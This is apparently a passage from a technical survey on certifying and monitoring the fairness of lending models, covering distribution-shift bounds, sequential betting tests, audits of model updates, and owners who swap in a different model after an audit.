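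A change in the groups' relative sizes does not by itself change the gap between their approval rates. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show that if group b's share π of the population changes and everything within each group stays the same, the overall approval rate moves along a straight line from group a's rate to group b's. The slope of that line is the gap, which doesn't depend on π. They call changes in group shares the main driver of bias in deployment, but by their own result such changes don't affect this gap.

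Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, consider the more general case in which some subgroups become more or less common while the makeup of each subgroup stays the same. Their training algorithms return a model only if it passes a high-confidence fairness test for the new mix, or for every mix within stated limits.

An auditor can apply the same idea to the income bands. If the auditor knows the new mix, they can weight each old record from group b by its band's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.8 for the high band and 1.2 for the low one. The weighted approval rate is then an unbiased estimate of the new one. With 1,000 applicants per group and δ = 0.05, the one-sided Hoeffding margin grows from 5.5 to 6.0 points, because one record can now count for as much as 1.2. If the auditor knows only that group b's high-band share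 will be between 35% and 60%, the worst case is at 35%, where the gap is ten points.

### Bounds for shifts of limited size

Often nobody knows which subgroups will grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, limit how far the gap can move if the population changes by no more than a stated amount. One of their bounds covers label shift, in which the share of people who would repay changes, but the inputs of those who would repay and those who would default stay the same within each group. True and false positive rates then don't change, so certificates for equality of opportunity and predictive equality survive. The gap in approval rates can grow by at most

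B_a · |TPR_a − FPR_a| + B_b · |TPR_b − FPR_b|,

where B is the largest change in the share of a group who would repay, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. For the lender in the opening example, a change of up to five points in each group could raise the gap from 14.5 to 20.25 points. The worst case requires the groups to move in opposite directions. If repayment fell by five points in both, the gap would shrink by a quarter of a point. The bound is also larger for more accurate models, since they respond more to real changes in who would repay.

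Their other main bound allows the mix of inputs to change. Let ω be the new frequency of an applicant's inputs within a group divided by the old frequency, and let β be the group's approval rate at the audit. Each group can add at most

√(β(1 − β) · Var(ω))

to the gap. In the income example, this gives 9.8 points for group b and nothing for group a, so the new gap is at most 13.8 points. The true figure was eight. The bound is loose because it covers the possibility that the shift follows the line between approved and refused applicants exactly.

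Chen and colleagues compared these bounds with US census data on 1.6 million people from 2014 to 2018. Changes over time within a state looked more like label shift. The bound for label shift overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like a change in inputs, and the bound on approval rates for that kind of change was useful only at some cut-offs.

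Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, certify any black-box model for all new populations within a chosen Hellinger distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. But the certificate covers only populations in which every group has the same repayment rate. In the opening example the rates are 70% and 50%, and the nearest such population is about 0.07 away, so there is nothing to certify at smaller distances. The certificate also bounds the gap only indirectly, by limiting the model's errors. If the model errs for at most a share ε of each combination of group and outcome, the gaps are at most ε. The example lender refuses 25% of the good borrowers in group b, so this method can't certify a gap below 25 points, although the true positive rates differ by only five points.

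Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, directly bound a blind classifier's gap across all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's inputs would have to move to turn one population into another. In the simplest version, no applicant's inputs may move by more than r. In the worst case, the gap then grows by the share of the favored group within r of being approved plus the share of the other group within r of being refused. If those shares are 3% and 2%, a gap of four points could become nine. They hold the share of each combination of group and outcome fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover label shift. They also assume that applicants don't pile up at the decision boundary, so the guarantee isn't fully distribution-free.

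Somebody has to choose a limit on the shift before the new applicants arrive, and all these bounds depend on it. If the actual shift is larger, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When people respond to the model

The model itself can cause the shift. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those less than m below the cut-off try to raise their scores. The closer they are to the cut-off, the more likely they are to succeed. A share m/2 of the group moves from refusal to approval, which is 10% when the cut-off is 0.5 and m = 0.2. If only one group is able to make the effort, the gap in approval rates changes by ten percentage points.

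The general bound for changed inputs is 18 points here, so it holds. But the formula that Chen and colleagues print for this example leaves out the square root and gives only 3.3 points, less than the change it is supposed to limit.

### Why repeating an audit is risky

The obvious response to a changing population is to audit again. Suppose a lender's gap is exactly τ and an auditor tests fresh records every month, with a 5% chance of a false certificate each time. The chance of at least one false certificate within a year is

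1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Adding each month's records to the old ones, instead of starting afresh, slows the growth in the chance of a false certificate but doesn't stop it. If the auditor keeps testing at the same significance level forever, a false certificate eventually becomes certain. A lender that may ask for another audit after each failure can therefore keep asking until it passes.

One remedy is to give each test a smaller failure probability than the last, δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, so that the total is at most δ. However, the tenth test then has a failure probability of only 0.005%, and its Hoeffding margin is 82% wider than that of a single test on the same number of records.

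### Auditing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every record. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model is unfair. In the basic version, the null hypothesis is that the two groups have equal rates.

Before each round, the auditor chooses a stake λ, using only past results. The auditor then draws one applicant from each group and multiplies the current wealth by

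1 + λ(Ŷ_a − Ŷ_b),

where Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With λ = 0.2, the first four rounds might go like this.

| Round | Applicant from group a | Applicant from group b | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.15 |

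If both groups have the same approval rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the auditor stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the auditor flags the model when the wealth reaches 20. The auditor can monitor the model continuously because the 5% limit on false alarms holds no matter when they stop.

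If there is a gap, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. When the lender approves 80% of group a and 70% of group b, the best fixed stake is about 0.26, and the wealth takes about 225 pairs on average to reach 20. The auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake, λ, after each round with a standard online learning rule. Up to constants, the expected number of rounds is at most log(1/(Δ²δ))/Δ², where Δ is the gap.

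In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating an ordinary test at an unadjusted level produced far too many false alarms. Repeating it with a shrinking failure probability usually took longer than betting to find a real gap.

To allow a tolerance τ, the auditor changes the null hypothesis to a gap of at most τ and splits the starting money between two games, one for each direction of the gap. The multiplier in the first game is 1 + λ(Ŷ_a − Ŷ_b − τ), and the auditor flags the model if either game multiplies its own starting money by 2/δ. Here λ must not be negative. Chugg and colleagues' stated range includes negative values, but a negative λ bets that the gap is smaller than τ, so the money would grow even for a perfectly equal model.

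### Betting for a certificate

As published, the method can only flag a model. To certify, the auditor has to reverse the bet and take "the gap is τ or more" as the null hypothesis, as with a fixed sample. The two games then use the multipliers

1 + λ(τ − (Ŷ_a − Ŷ_b)) and 1 + λ(τ + (Ŷ_a − Ŷ_b)),

with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − τ). The auditor certifies once both games have reached 1/δ. If group a's rate exceeds group b's by τ or more, the first game reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and the second game covers the opposite case, so the auditor doesn't need to split δ.

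If a lender approves 80% of both groups and the tolerance is five points, each game takes about 770 pairs on average with the best fixed stake. The auditor has to wait for both games to finish. A one-sided Hoeffding test needs about 2,800 applicants per group for a 90% chance of passing the same lender. Betting needs fewer applicants on average because it adapts to the actual variance of the decisions, but an unlucky run can take much longer.

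Certifying and flagging behave differently when the gap changes over time. Chugg and colleagues' test remains valid under drift for the hypothesis that the gap is zero at every moment, so crossing the limit shows that a gap existed at some point, which is enough for a flag. In the reversed test, crossing the limit shows only that the gap was below τ at some point, possibly months ago. An auditor could therefore certify the model from a short recent period and then run the flagging test as an alarm. The absence of an alarm doesn't renew the certificate, because the test can take a very long time to detect a gap slightly above τ.

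Monitoring also depends on knowing outcomes. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that equality of opportunity often cannot be measured when a deployed model makes its predictions, because true outcomes are unavailable then. A lender can compare approval rates the same day but may wait years to learn who repaid.

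### Updates to the model

If a lender retrains its model every month, auditing each version from scratch is expensive. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes auditing a whole class of permitted updates at once. The lender tells the auditor which models it may want to use later, and the auditor looks for those that have the same gap in approval rates as the current one. "Weak" auditing requires finding at least one such model, while "strong" auditing requires finding all of them.

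For a finite list of M models, the paper's bound for weak auditing is of order

(18/ε²) · log(8M/δ)

records per group, where ε is the permitted error. Taking the constants at face value, a list of 1,000 models with ε = δ = 0.05 needs about 86,000 records per group. A union bound gives a cheaper answer to the question a lender is more likely to ask, which is whether each model on the list is within tolerance. For a margin of five points on all 1,000 models, the one-sided Hoeffding test needs about 4,000 people per group, compared with 1,200 for a single model. The auditor must be able to run every listed model on the same records.

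Permitted updates can also form an infinite class, such as all linear rules. The number of records needed then depends on the "SP dimension", which counts the different ways the class can treat members of the two groups. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, and for linear rules with two inputs it is about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3. Even so, the upper bound at ε = 0.05 is about 2.5 million records with groups of equal size. No sample is large enough for a class with infinite VC dimension.

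The paper's definition of strong auditing also contradicts itself when a model's error is exactly ε, because it requires the auditor to exclude every model whose error is ε or more and include every model whose error is ε or less. The stated guarantee for all finite lists therefore can't be right without an allowance for borderline models.

A lender that makes small updates has a simpler option. If an update changes the decision for at most 1% of the people in each group, the gap moves by at most two percentage points. The lender needs group labels to check this, since 1% of all applicants could be 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of them.

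### An owner who deploys a different model

The results so far assume that the owner is honest about which model it uses. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much damage a dishonest owner can do. In their setup, the auditor inspects the model's decisions on B records from a fixed dataset. The owner then deploys a different model that makes the same decisions on those B records but can make any decisions on the rest.

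To widen the gap in approval rates, the owner approves people it had refused in the favored group and refuses people it had approved in the other. Let N be the number of people in these two categories. However well the auditor chooses the B records, the owner can raise the gap by at least

(N − B) / (size of the larger group),

or by zero if B exceeds N. In the opening example, the lender refused 380 people in group a and approved 475 in group b, so N is 855. After an audit of 100 records, it can add 75.5 points to the gap of 14.5. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to inspect 855 of the 2,000 records, and would have to pick exactly the right ones.

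Auditors normally also want the sample to reflect the model's true gap, which leaves them less freedom to guard vulnerable records. If the 100 records must include 50 from each group and reproduce the gap to within five points, the guaranteed increase rises to 79.5 points.

These bounds assume that the owner can build a model with any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues tested owners limited to logistic regression or a small neural network, the increases in unfairness were consistently below the theoretical figures. On COMPAS, an owner limited to logistic regression could increase unfairness very little once the auditor had inspected more than about 50 records. A large model that can memorize the audited cases is closer to the worst case.

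### When the auditor chooses the queries

The active auditing method of Ajarra and Basu, which chooses test cases adaptively, concentrates on cases where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. It starts with a pool of cases drawn from the population, of size

(D + log(4/δ)) / ε,

where D measures the complexity of the comparisons that the owner's class of models can produce. For D = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the pool has 288 cases. Up to a constant factor, the auditor never needs more queries than that, while the lower bound is about 10. For D = 10,000, the pool grows to about 200,000 cases, far more than Hoeffding's inequality requires for two groups. The advantage over random sampling therefore depends on the owner using a fairly simple class of models, and on the auditor knowing which class it is.

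Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who watches the audit and falsifies answers when the estimated gap looks bad. Their robust version needs extra queries but still works if the owner corrupts each comparison with probability below one half, whatever has happened before. One half matters because repeating a comparison makes the majority answer more reliable only if each answer is more likely to be true than false. If the owner falsifies 30% of answers, the majority of 87 repeated answers is wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

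A lender that answers every audit query from a separate, fairer model breaks that assumption, and repeating the queries only confirms the false answer. The auditor can avoid this by sampling decisions the lender has already sent to real applicants and checking them against the letters the applicants received. When the lender makes a decision, it then doesn't know whether the auditor will check it.
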